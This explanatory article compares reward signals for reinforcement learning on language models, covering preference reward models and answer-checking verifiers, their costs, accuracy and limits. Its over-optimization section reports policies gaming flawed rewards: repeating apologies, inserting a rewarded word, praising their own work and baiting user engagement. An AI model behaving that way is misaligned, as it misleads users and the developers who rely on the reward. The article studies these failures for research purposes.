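# Reward signals for reinforcement learning on language models: preference models, verifiers and full training runs compared by cost and reach

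## What a reward signal does in training, and how its cost is counted

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Developers first train it to predict very large amounts of existing text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model writes its own outputs, something outside the model gives each output a number, and training adjusts the model so that outputs with high numbers become more likely. Developers used this procedure to train ChatGPT on human feedback and to produce the long step-by-step reasoning of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

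The language model in training is the policy. A rollout is one output sampled from the policy, and the reward is the number it receives as a score. Rewards have several sources. A reward model is a second network trained on human comparisons to score responses. A verifier is a program that matches answers or runs tests. A judge is a language model that grades responses in text. A full-evaluation reward, the most expensive source, comes from training a model on the rollout, or as the rollout specifies, and then testing that model.

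### One step of training

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as a generate–evaluate–update loop. Each step takes a batch of prompts, samples several rollouts for every prompt, scores them all and updates the policy's weights. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each, so a single step needed 8,192 rewards. The next step samples and scores new rollouts from the updated policy. Some systems run faster by using rollouts that are a few updates old, but they still need a steady supply of new rewards.

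Training tries to raise the average reward, written $J(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights. The direction in which to move the weights is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a rollout, $r$ its reward, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that the policy produces $y$ from $x$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the change in weights that makes $y$ more likely, and the reward only multiplies this term. In practice the trainer averages the expression over the sampled rollouts.

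This formula does not contain a derivative of the reward, so almost anything that produces a number can serve as the reward. A pattern match and a test score from another model's training run both work, even though neither has a useful derivative.

Supervised fine-tuning has nearly the same form as reinforcement learning. The trainer takes a fixed set of prompts with good responses and raises the probability of each response, token by token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes both methods as one expression, in which supervised fine-tuning gives every example a coefficient of 1. Reinforcement learning replaces the 1 with a coefficient that depends on the reward, and it takes its examples from the policy.

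Used raw, the reward makes a poor coefficient. If every rollout scores between 6 and 8, the update pushes all of them up, some a little harder than others, and the useful difference drowns in sampling noise. The remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward the policy would ordinarily get on that prompt. What remains is the advantage: positive for a better-than-usual rollout, negative for a worse one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, estimates the baseline with a critic, a further network typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt:

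$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar r$ is the average reward in its group, and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in rollout $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can shift a token's probability, and often penalizes drifting too far from the starting model. Groups of four rollouts are enough to show how the formula behaves.

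| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 0.51, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.5025 | 0.0043 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first row, one of the four rollouts solved the problem. The update makes that rollout more likely and the three failures less likely, and it weights the success three times as heavily as each failure.

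In the third row, a difference of one hundredth produces the same advantages. This is good if the difference is real, but if it is noise in the reward, GRPO amplifies it just as much. That is a concern for any signal that returns fine-grained scores with some randomness in them. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) makes a related objection, that the division gives questions different weights depending on how much their rewards vary, which the paper calls a difficulty bias. Its variant, Dr. GRPO, keeps the subtraction and drops the division, so the third row's advantages shrink to +0.0075 and −0.0025. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this variant matches, up to a constant factor, an earlier method that compares each rollout with the average of all the others.

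### Groups that teach nothing

The last row of the table matters most for cost. When all the rewards in a group are equal, whether the rollouts were all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient. Gholipour and colleagues call such a group degenerate and point out that it has still used its full generation budget; it has also used its full reward budget.

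Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and the reward is 1 or 0. A group of $G$ rollouts is degenerate, meaning all its rewards are the same, with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. For a hard problem with $p=0.1$, that is about 66% with four rollouts and 19% with sixteen. Larger groups waste fewer prompts but need more rewards per prompt, which is a drawback when each reward is expensive.

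*Selective Rollout* (2026) notes that degenerate groups also shrink the training update, because the loss is averaged over all rollouts, including those with zero advantage. These made up about 40% of the batch on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played out in text. *DAPO* samples extra prompts and discards those that the policy gets entirely right or entirely wrong. Adding this filter, the last in a series of changes, raised the trained model's score from 42% to 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The filter can identify a degenerate group only after its rewards are computed, though this hardly matters when rewards take little compute. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that the standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards is exactly the size of the training update, which is largest when the answers split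 evenly between right and wrong.

### Reading, writing and training

Forward passes, generation and training account for most of the computing in this subject. A forward pass runs text once through the network's layers and usually outputs next-token probabilities, though a reward model outputs a single score. Generation repeats the forward pass for each new token. Training runs a forward pass and then a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change.

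*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a model with $N$ parameters (weights) needs about $2N$ arithmetic operations per token for a forward pass and about $6N$ per token for training. The $2N$ comes from one multiplication and one addition per weight. The backward pass adds about $4N$, twice as much as the forward pass, because it has to compute gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer, as *CWM* (2025) explains. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a forward pass over a 1,000-token text therefore takes about $1.4\times10^{13}$ operations, and training on that text once takes about $4.2\times10^{13}$.

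The rule leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the earlier ones and needs more compute as the text gets longer. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the omitted compute, as a fraction of the rule's estimate, is roughly the text length divided by twelve times the model's internal width. For a width of 4,096, that is 2% at 1,000 tokens but a third at 16,000, so the rule underestimates the compute for long reasoning rollouts.

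Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by freezing its original weights and training only small matrices added alongside them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, for example, LoRA might add the product of a 4,096 by 32 matrix and a 32 by 4,096 one, which leaves about 1.6% as many numbers to train. This saves a lot of memory but much less arithmetic, because the forward pass still uses all the frozen weights and the backward pass still has to go through them to reach the added matrices. Training skips only the gradients of the frozen weights themselves, which reduces the arithmetic from about $6N$ to a little over $4N$ operations per token.

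Generating a token takes as much arithmetic as reading one under the $2N$ rule, but far more time. A processor that reads a text already has all the tokens, so it can fetch each weight from memory once and apply it to hundreds or thousands of them together. During generation, each token depends on the one before, so the processor has to fetch every weight again for each new token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates the effect for a 70-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A100, as if the whole model fitted on the chip. The A100 can do 156 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, but generating a single response requires only one operation per byte. The chip therefore uses about 0.6% of its arithmetic capacity and produces some 14 tokens a second, compared with more than 2,000 at full capacity.

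Generating many responses together helps, because one fetch of the weights serves all of them. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* puts the break-even point at about 240 simultaneous responses on one of Google's TPU chips. Memory becomes a limit before that, because each response needs its own cache of intermediate results for the tokens so far. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, one cache of 8,192 tokens takes 6.7 gigabytes, so four caches take more memory than the model itself. In the guide's idealised calculation, going from 1 response to 240 raises that model's total output less than fivefold.

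A reward model reads the finished rollout and returns a score in one forward pass. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes this as taking considerably less compute than generating the rollout. A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a grade has to generate text, which is slower per token than reading it.

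Generation is also why developers can often ignore the time spent computing the reward. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements in which producing rollouts took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of a step's time, though in their own tests, with shorter responses, the share was 49% to 58%. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65% to 72%. A reward that is quick to compute takes up little of the remaining time. However, Gholipour and colleagues warn that running tests or querying a judge can hold up the whole step. A reward that requires its own training run takes more time than generation does.

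### Fixed cost, marginal cost and reach

The accounting for any reward signal fits on one line:

$$\text{total cost}=\text{fixed cost}+\text{number of rewards}\times\text{marginal cost}$$

The fixed cost is whatever a developer must spend before the first reward, such as paying people to compare responses, training a reward model on their choices, collecting problems with known answers, or writing tests. The marginal cost is the cost of each additional reward, and its natural unit is the GPU-second, which is one graphics processor in use for one second. At *DAPO*'s batch size, a marginal cost of one GPU-second adds 8,192 GPU-seconds to every step, or about two and a quarter hours on a single processor. Spreading the work over more processors takes less time but doesn't change the total cost.

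When two signals would do the same job, the one with the higher fixed cost and lower marginal cost is cheaper overall if the run is long enough. The break-even number of rewards is the difference in fixed costs divided by the difference in marginal costs. Reinforcement learning uses so many rewards that paying more up front is usually cheaper.

Fixed costs can recur. *DeepSeekMath* notes that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the policy after it has changed, and its iterative version of GRPO keeps retraining the reward model on new rollouts. Cost should also be counted per useful reward, because degenerate groups provide no training signal. If 40% of rewards fall in such groups, each useful one costs about 1.7 times the nominal figure.

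A reward signal's cost means little unless we also know what kinds of output the signal can judge. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates this with two questions. The first asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and a one-line program can check whether the model answers 77. The second asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, which can vary in clarity and completeness, so comparing it with a stored string can't determine how good it is. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) writes the two cases as the same objective with a different reward, $r$. With a verifier, $r$ is 1 if the response matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise, so every prompt needs a reference answer. With a reward model, $r$ is a learned score, and the prompt alone is enough.

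Developers also can't count on training in one area to carry over to another. Bhaskar and colleagues trained models on everyday requests, using a preference reward model, and compared them with similar-sized models trained mainly on mathematics. Their models scored 10 to 25 points higher on average across chat and creative-writing benchmarks. A cheap signal that covers only a narrow range of tasks may therefore give no feedback on much of the work a model is meant to do.

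*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) gives the comparison with the widest spread in compute. Its method, SEAL, trains a model to write its own fine-tuning data. A reward based on human preferences typically takes one forward pass, and a reward for a verified answer may take only a pattern match. Each SEAL reward requires fine-tuning and testing an entire model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Unlike the other two, the SEAL reward directly measures whether training on a piece of text makes a model better.

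## Reward models trained on human preferences

A reward model learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, but most readers have a preference. People can often pick the better of two answers even when they couldn't write either one.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, established the usual procedure, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). The team hired 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for each prompt, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team used PPO to train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. The rankings covered 33,000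 prompts, and the 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning needed no labels. The contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### From choices to scores

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Developers add a small layer that converts the network's internal state at the last token of a response into a single number. Raters never supply such numbers, because they only say which response is better. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects the two. It gives each item $i$ a strength $p_i>0$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. As Lambert shows, writing each strength as $e^{r}$ and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_{\text{chosen}}}$ gives

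$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected})=\frac{e^{r_{\text{chosen}}}}{e^{r_{\text{chosen}}}+e^{r_{\text{rejected}}}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}=\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training looks for the weights that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. That is the same as minimizing the average, over all pairs, of the loss

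$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% probability of the rater's choice, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 31% and the loss 1.17. The slope of the loss with respect to either score has a magnitude of one minus the probability, which is 0.31 for the correctly ordered pair and 0.69 for the wrongly ordered one. Training raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one in both cases, but more strongly when the pair is wrongly ordered.

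The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. This does no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. The loss also doesn't account for how strongly the rater preferred one response. Meta added a margin for strong preferences in Llama 2, but dropped it in Llama 3 after the benefit shrank at larger scale.

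Ranking several outputs yields more pairs than a single comparison. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between 4 and 9 outputs per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and a reward model overfits if they are scattered through the training data, so the team kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch. Developers also commonly train on the data only once to avoid overfitting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* considers a reward model good if it agrees with the recorded choice on 68–75% of unseen pairs, and warns that a higher figure often means the model has learned quirks of the labeling.

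After this training the weights stay fixed, and each rollout gets its score in one forward pass.

### The price of a comparison

Published prices for one human comparison differ by a factor of fifty. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the lowest, for open reward models from the Chinese company Skywork AI. Its annotators took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) calculates a price by dividing an earlier project's crowdworker bill by the number of conversations collected. The highest prices are in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, which assigns three annotators to every pair.

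| Source | Human comparisons | Price each | Implied bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues, largest main budget | 10,000 | $1.30 | $13,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | about 80,000–120,000 | $0.10–$0.70 | $8,000–$84,000 |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | 100,000–500,000 | $2–$5 | $200,000–$2.5 million |

The middle row leaves out unpaid work by some of the paper's authors, and the last row assumes the price covers all three annotators. Commercial contracts are at the upper end, and Lambert describes a deal of about $500,000 as a smaller one. The vendor delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer often throws out much of the early data while the two sides work out what they want.

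Labels from a language model cost far less than human labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated $0.67 for a human comparison of two summaries and $0.06 for one by GPT-4. Banerjee and colleagues used open models to produce complete examples, including the conversation and both responses, for one or two cents each.

They then compared human and machine labels at equal budgets by training three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs labeled one way or the other. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly on the pairs and needs no reward model. For general helpfulness, $1,000 bought 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 machine-made ones. At every equal budget they tried, from $100 to $1,000, the machine-labeled data did at least as well as the human data. Two of the three models passed the best machine-labeled result on helpfulness only with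 $13,000 of human labels, and none did on summarization. A language model graded these results and may be biased toward data that another language model labeled, although on 50 comparisons per task it agreed with two human graders about as often as they agreed with each other.

The machine-labeled results leveled off after a few hundred dollars, which Banerjee and colleagues attributed to the quality of the data. Liu and colleagues met a similar limit while building a much stronger reward model. The model's average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points when language models alone filtered new pairs, and by 2.3 points when people filtered them. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought almost no improvement, but 290,000 carefully filtered pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues use a small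 set of human labels to guide language models that label the rest. In their example budget of $50,000, half could buy 50,000 human labels at 50 cents each, and the other half 500,000 guided machine labels at 5 cents each.

### Training, memory and the next reward

Compute is a small part of the fixed cost. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) reports that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA on 10,000 mathematics examples took about an hour on a processor that rents for $1.75 an hour. That is less than 0.02 cents per example, compared with 50 cents to a dollar for a person to label one.

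The $6N$ rule gives a similar result for a full reward model. If each response and its prompt total 1,000 tokens, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 290,000 pairs takes about $2.8\times10^{19}$ operations. A processor that sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second would finish in about 19 hours. Human labels for the same pairs would cost $145,000 at 50 cents each.

During reinforcement learning, the reward model must stay in memory, either on the policy's processors or on others. A reward model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A policy of the same size needs several times as much because training also stores gradients and the optimizer's running averages, which the frozen reward model doesn't need. Smaller reward models can be good enough. Liu and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model, which takes 3.4 gigabytes, scored higher on average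 across seven benchmarks than the 70-billion-parameter model, which takes 140 gigabytes.

On the same assumptions, scoring one more rollout takes a few hundredths of a GPU-second. Without a reward model, people would have to judge the rollouts. Comparing the 8,192 rollouts in a *DAPO* batch in separate pairs would take 4,096 comparisons, which would cost $5,325 per training step at $1.30 each.

If the labels cost $100,000, they add $1.63 per reward to a run that uses 61,440 rewards, and 1.2 cents per reward to a run of 1,000 steps at *DAPO*'s batch size. Even 1.2 cents is far more than a forward pass costs. Developers can avoid the labeling cost by downloading an open reward model, as Bhaskar and colleagues did for runs of the smaller size.

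### Labels that go out of date

As the policy changes, it starts to produce responses unlike any that the raters compared, and the reward model scores these less reliably. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that more labeled data from the starting model can't solve this, because the standard procedure may not reach the best policy even with an unlimited amount of it.

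The direct remedy is to buy new labels. Ouyang and colleagues describe collecting comparisons of the current best policy's outputs and using them to train a new reward model, then a new policy, although most of their data came from the earlier, supervised models. Llama 2's developers collected preference data in 14 stages. Lambert notes that buyers must have the training system ready before the data arrives, because labels that aren't used immediately often become stale. Later rounds also seem to help less. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining on new feedback slowed the decline in reward quality, with smaller gains each time.

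Some methods try to update the reward model without paying raters again. The off-policy method uses the labels already collected to correct the reward model for the current policy's outputs, and it reached a higher final reward than ordinary PPO, which stagnated. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal states, which change during training even when the text stays the same. Neither method adds human judgments of the new responses, so they can get more use out of existing labels but can't replace the information in fresh ones.

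### What raters can judge

Human comparisons can train a model on any quality that raters can rank, such as tone, clarity, helpfulness and style. Raters can also judge some factual accuracy if they have the evidence in front of them. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, though part of that gain may come from training on example answers written by contractors.

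Responses are harder to compare when the comparison requires outside knowledge, and Liu and colleagues found pairs that people without expertise in the subject couldn't easily judge. Preferences from raters who saw only the conversation and two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points, while preferences from raters who also had search engines, language-model assistants and detailed guidelines improved it by 3.2. A "human preference" in such a dataset may therefore involve a good deal of checking by machine, and its reach depends on the rater's tools as well as the rater.

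Comparisons don't measure absolute quality. If both responses are wrong, the rater still picks one, and the reward model learns to score that one higher. A rater who spends at most five minutes on a pair can't run a long experiment, read a large program closely or wait to see whether a business plan works. For such tasks, the label records how convincing the work looks, so training on it rewards the policy for looking convincing.

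Bhaskar and colleagues tested their models on IFEval, a benchmark with requirements such as "do not use commas", which a short program can check. Reinforcement learning with a preference reward lowered one Llama model's score from 50.5 to 36.8. The researchers attribute the drop to the reward model, which has trouble telling whether a response follows even plain instructions like these.

When people disagree, a reward model may have no single ranking of responses to learn. In *Human or Synthetic?*, two annotators chose the same response in 80% of helpfulness comparisons but only 60% of summarization ones. Lambert adds in a lecture that preferences change over time and with how a question is framed, and that one score has to combine honesty, tone, length, format and taste. When Liu and colleagues mixed pairs that expressed opposite preferences, their reward models tended to rely on superficial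 cues such as text formatting.

### Over-optimization

Reinforcement learning searches for responses that the reward model scores highly, including some that it scores highly by mistake. These mistakes would matter little if they stayed random, but the search favors responses that benefit from them. Past a certain point, the reward keeps rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call over-optimization.

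Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without paying for a huge number of human labels. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and called its score the gold reward. This model labeled 100,000 response pairs, which they used to train proxies, smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized responses against a proxy and checked the gold reward.

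They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x))$ over the new policy's responses. It is zero if the policy $\pi$ still matches the starting policy $\pi_0$, and it grows as the two move apart. With $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gold reward followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

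Best-of-$n$ means sampling $n$ responses from the starting policy and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. With made-up values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the best-of-$n$ gold reward peaks at $d=2$, where $n$ is about 150, and falls back to its starting level by $d=4$. Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-$n$ curve on up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed it on up to 60,000.

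Larger proxy reward models and more data both gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times didn't help, while four times as much new data helped substantially, so extra compute couldn't replace labels. A larger policy gained less from optimization but reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

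Random error alone can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and that the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same spread. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects equally for quality and noise, so the gold reward would rise half as much as the proxy but never fall. Since it did fall, the proxies must also have had other kinds of error, such as errors that get worse for unusual responses.

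Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the number of labels limits the possible gain. They treat gold rewards as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of $m$ such draws lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average, and $M$ comparisons give information about at most $2M$ responses. A separate argument shows that a policy can't gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ if its KL divergence is limited to $K$. Together these make the gain grow roughly as

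$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

So the KL limit should rise with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A lower limit leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and a higher one risks over-optimization. The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns. In this bare form, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the same range of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, and $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The results therefore support very slow growth more firmly than the square root specifically, although the larger proxies did favor the square root. The experiments only selected among or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written,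 so the law still needs to be tested on a policy that is being trained.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. Correcting for response length didn't stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

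Real reward models can fail on a single feature. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy kept apologizing, and training collapsed. Bhaskar and colleagues planted such a flaw by adding half a standard deviation to the reward of any response containing the word "absolutely". Within 100 steps, the share of rollouts with the word rose from 3% to 95%. In a model that reasoned before answering, the share reached 96% by step 70. Without this bonus, responses grew by almost 170 words on average, and both kinds of model more often praised their own work or ended with a question to keep the user engaged.

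The most common remedy is to subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward. In Gao and colleagues' tests, this had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. *PIRA* (2025) lists other approaches, including averaging the scores or weights of several reward models and estimating how uncertain a score is, but calls many of them complex and hard to apply.

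Better data has produced some of the clearest gains. Liu and colleagues started from a fine-tuned Llama model that averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks. Reinforcement learning lowered that average to 31.6 with Skywork's previous 8-billion-parameter reward model, but raised it to 40.9 with the new reward model, which is the same size.

### Reasoning under a preference reward

Training with verifiers made it standard for models to reason at length before answering mathematics and programming problems. Bhaskar and colleagues asked whether a preference reward could train the same habit for everyday requests. They used Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, some already tuned to follow instructions ("Instruct") and some not. They first fine-tuned each model on answers that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to about 6,000 prompts, with a written plan before each answer. They then ran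 GRPO on about 7,500 prompts from real users. The reward model scored only the final answer, so reasoning raised the reward only if it improved the answer.

Every reasoning model had a baseline that went through the same steps without reasoning. The table gives average scores across three chat benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning (RL).

| Starting model | No reasoning, before RL | No reasoning, after RL | Reasoning, before RL | Reasoning, after RL |
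|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 32.1 | 11.5 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 31.0 | 18.8 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5 | 35.8 | 19.4 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.1 | 31.8 | 21.1 | 39.2 |

The preference reward accounts for most of the improvement. Models trained with it to answer without reasoning gained 15 to 25 points, and the reasoning models finished another 3 to 8 points ahead. For the two models without earlier instruction tuning, that lead existed before reinforcement learning and shrank during it. In the two Instruct models it grew, from 0.9 to 8.2 points for Llama and from 4.0 to 7.4 for Qwen, which is better evidence that the models learned useful reasoning from the reward itself.

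The choice of reward model made a larger difference than reasoning did. With a weaker one, ArmoRM, the first Llama model reached 14.8 with reasoning. With the reward model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* it reached 39.0, but its score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell from 61.1 before reinforcement learning to 47.7 afterward. The main experiments used an earlier Skywork model, apparently the one that had lowered scores in Liu and colleagues' test. The two teams used different prompts and starting data, so a reward model that fails in one training setup may work well in another.

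Language models graded all three chat benchmarks, and their scores may reflect some of the same preferences as the reward model's. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore also ran a blind human comparison on 50 prompts. The reasoning version of the first Llama model beat its baseline on 31 of them. If the two models were equally good, the reasoning version would win on at least 31 prompts about 6% of the time.

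## Verifiers that match answers or run tests

Verifiers match answers or run tests instead of relying on raters' preferences, so developers don't have to buy new labels each time the policy changes. Researchers were training language models on such checks before the practice had a name. Lambert's history includes STaR and TRICE, methods from 2022 and 2023 that used known answers to train step-by-step reasoning, and several projects that trained models on the results of running code or checking proofs. The term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) comes from Tülu 3, a model that the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2024. Lambert, one of its developers, recalls that the team first planned to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. The later name also covers tasks such as programming, where many solutions can pass the same check.

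OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were the first successful models trained with verifiers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that DeepSeek-R1 popularized the method by combining verifiers with GRPO, and that most open reasoning models now rely on it. Developers use it at different stages. Open-Reasoner-Zero applies it directly to a model that has only learned to predict text, while Phi-4 Reasoning has supervised fine-tuning first. Other models learn from the outputs of a larger model already trained this way. A run can return to the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, and the final run for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a fully open model, took nearly four weeks on 220 GPUs.

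### From a response to a verdict

Math-Verify, an open-source checker from Hugging Face, has a typical design. According to its documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the program first searches the response for a final answer, using text patterns ordered from most specific to most general. If several passages match, it tries the last one first. It then converts the answer to an expression in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and finally compares that expression with the reference answer. Many developers ask the policy to write its answer inside `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX typesetting command, so that a single pattern can find it.

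Checkers also normalize both answers by removing differences that don't affect the meaning, such as spaces, dollar signs and alternative commands for the same fraction. They can then test for equality in several ways. A string comparison requires the same characters. A numeric comparison evaluates both answers and accepts a small difference. A symbolic comparison subtracts one expression from the other and simplifies the result. It accepts $(x+1)^2$ for $x^2+2x+1$ because the difference simplifies to zero.

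Suppose the reference answer is `\frac{1}{2}`, LaTeX for one half. A strict checker removes whitespace and compares characters. A lenient checker tries string comparison, then numeric comparison with a tolerance of one part in 10,000, then symbolic comparison.

| Final answer in the response | Strict checker | Lenient checker |
|---|---|---|
| `\frac{1}{2}` | 1 | 1 |
| `1/2` | 0 | 1 |
| `0.5` | 0 | 1 |
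| `0.50004` | 0 | 1 |
| `0.51` | 0 | 0 |

The strict checker rejects two correct answers. The lenient one accepts all three ways of writing one half, but it also accepts the wrong answer 0.50004, because it has a tolerance for rounded answers such as 0.33333 for one third.

PyTorch's reinforcement learning library includes a reward function for competition mathematics that compares answers symbolically if Math-Verify is installed and otherwise compares them as strings after stripping whitespace. If the reference answer is 1/2, the same training script can therefore reward 0.5 on one machine and not on another.

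### How accurate answer checkers are

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured both for three popular checkers. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets, sampled responses from several models, and had GPT-4o label each response against the reference answer. On a sample of 1,000 responses, GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two people. The table gives recall on responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and adds a general science dataset.

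| Checker | Main method | Average recall, mathematics | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | String matching | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | LaTeX parsing | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | LaTeX parsing | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Almost every answer the string matcher accepted was correct, with precision of at least 0.99 on every mathematics dataset and 0.98 on science. But it would reject about 140 of every 1,000 correct answers in mathematics and 650 in science. It also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers take more complicated forms.

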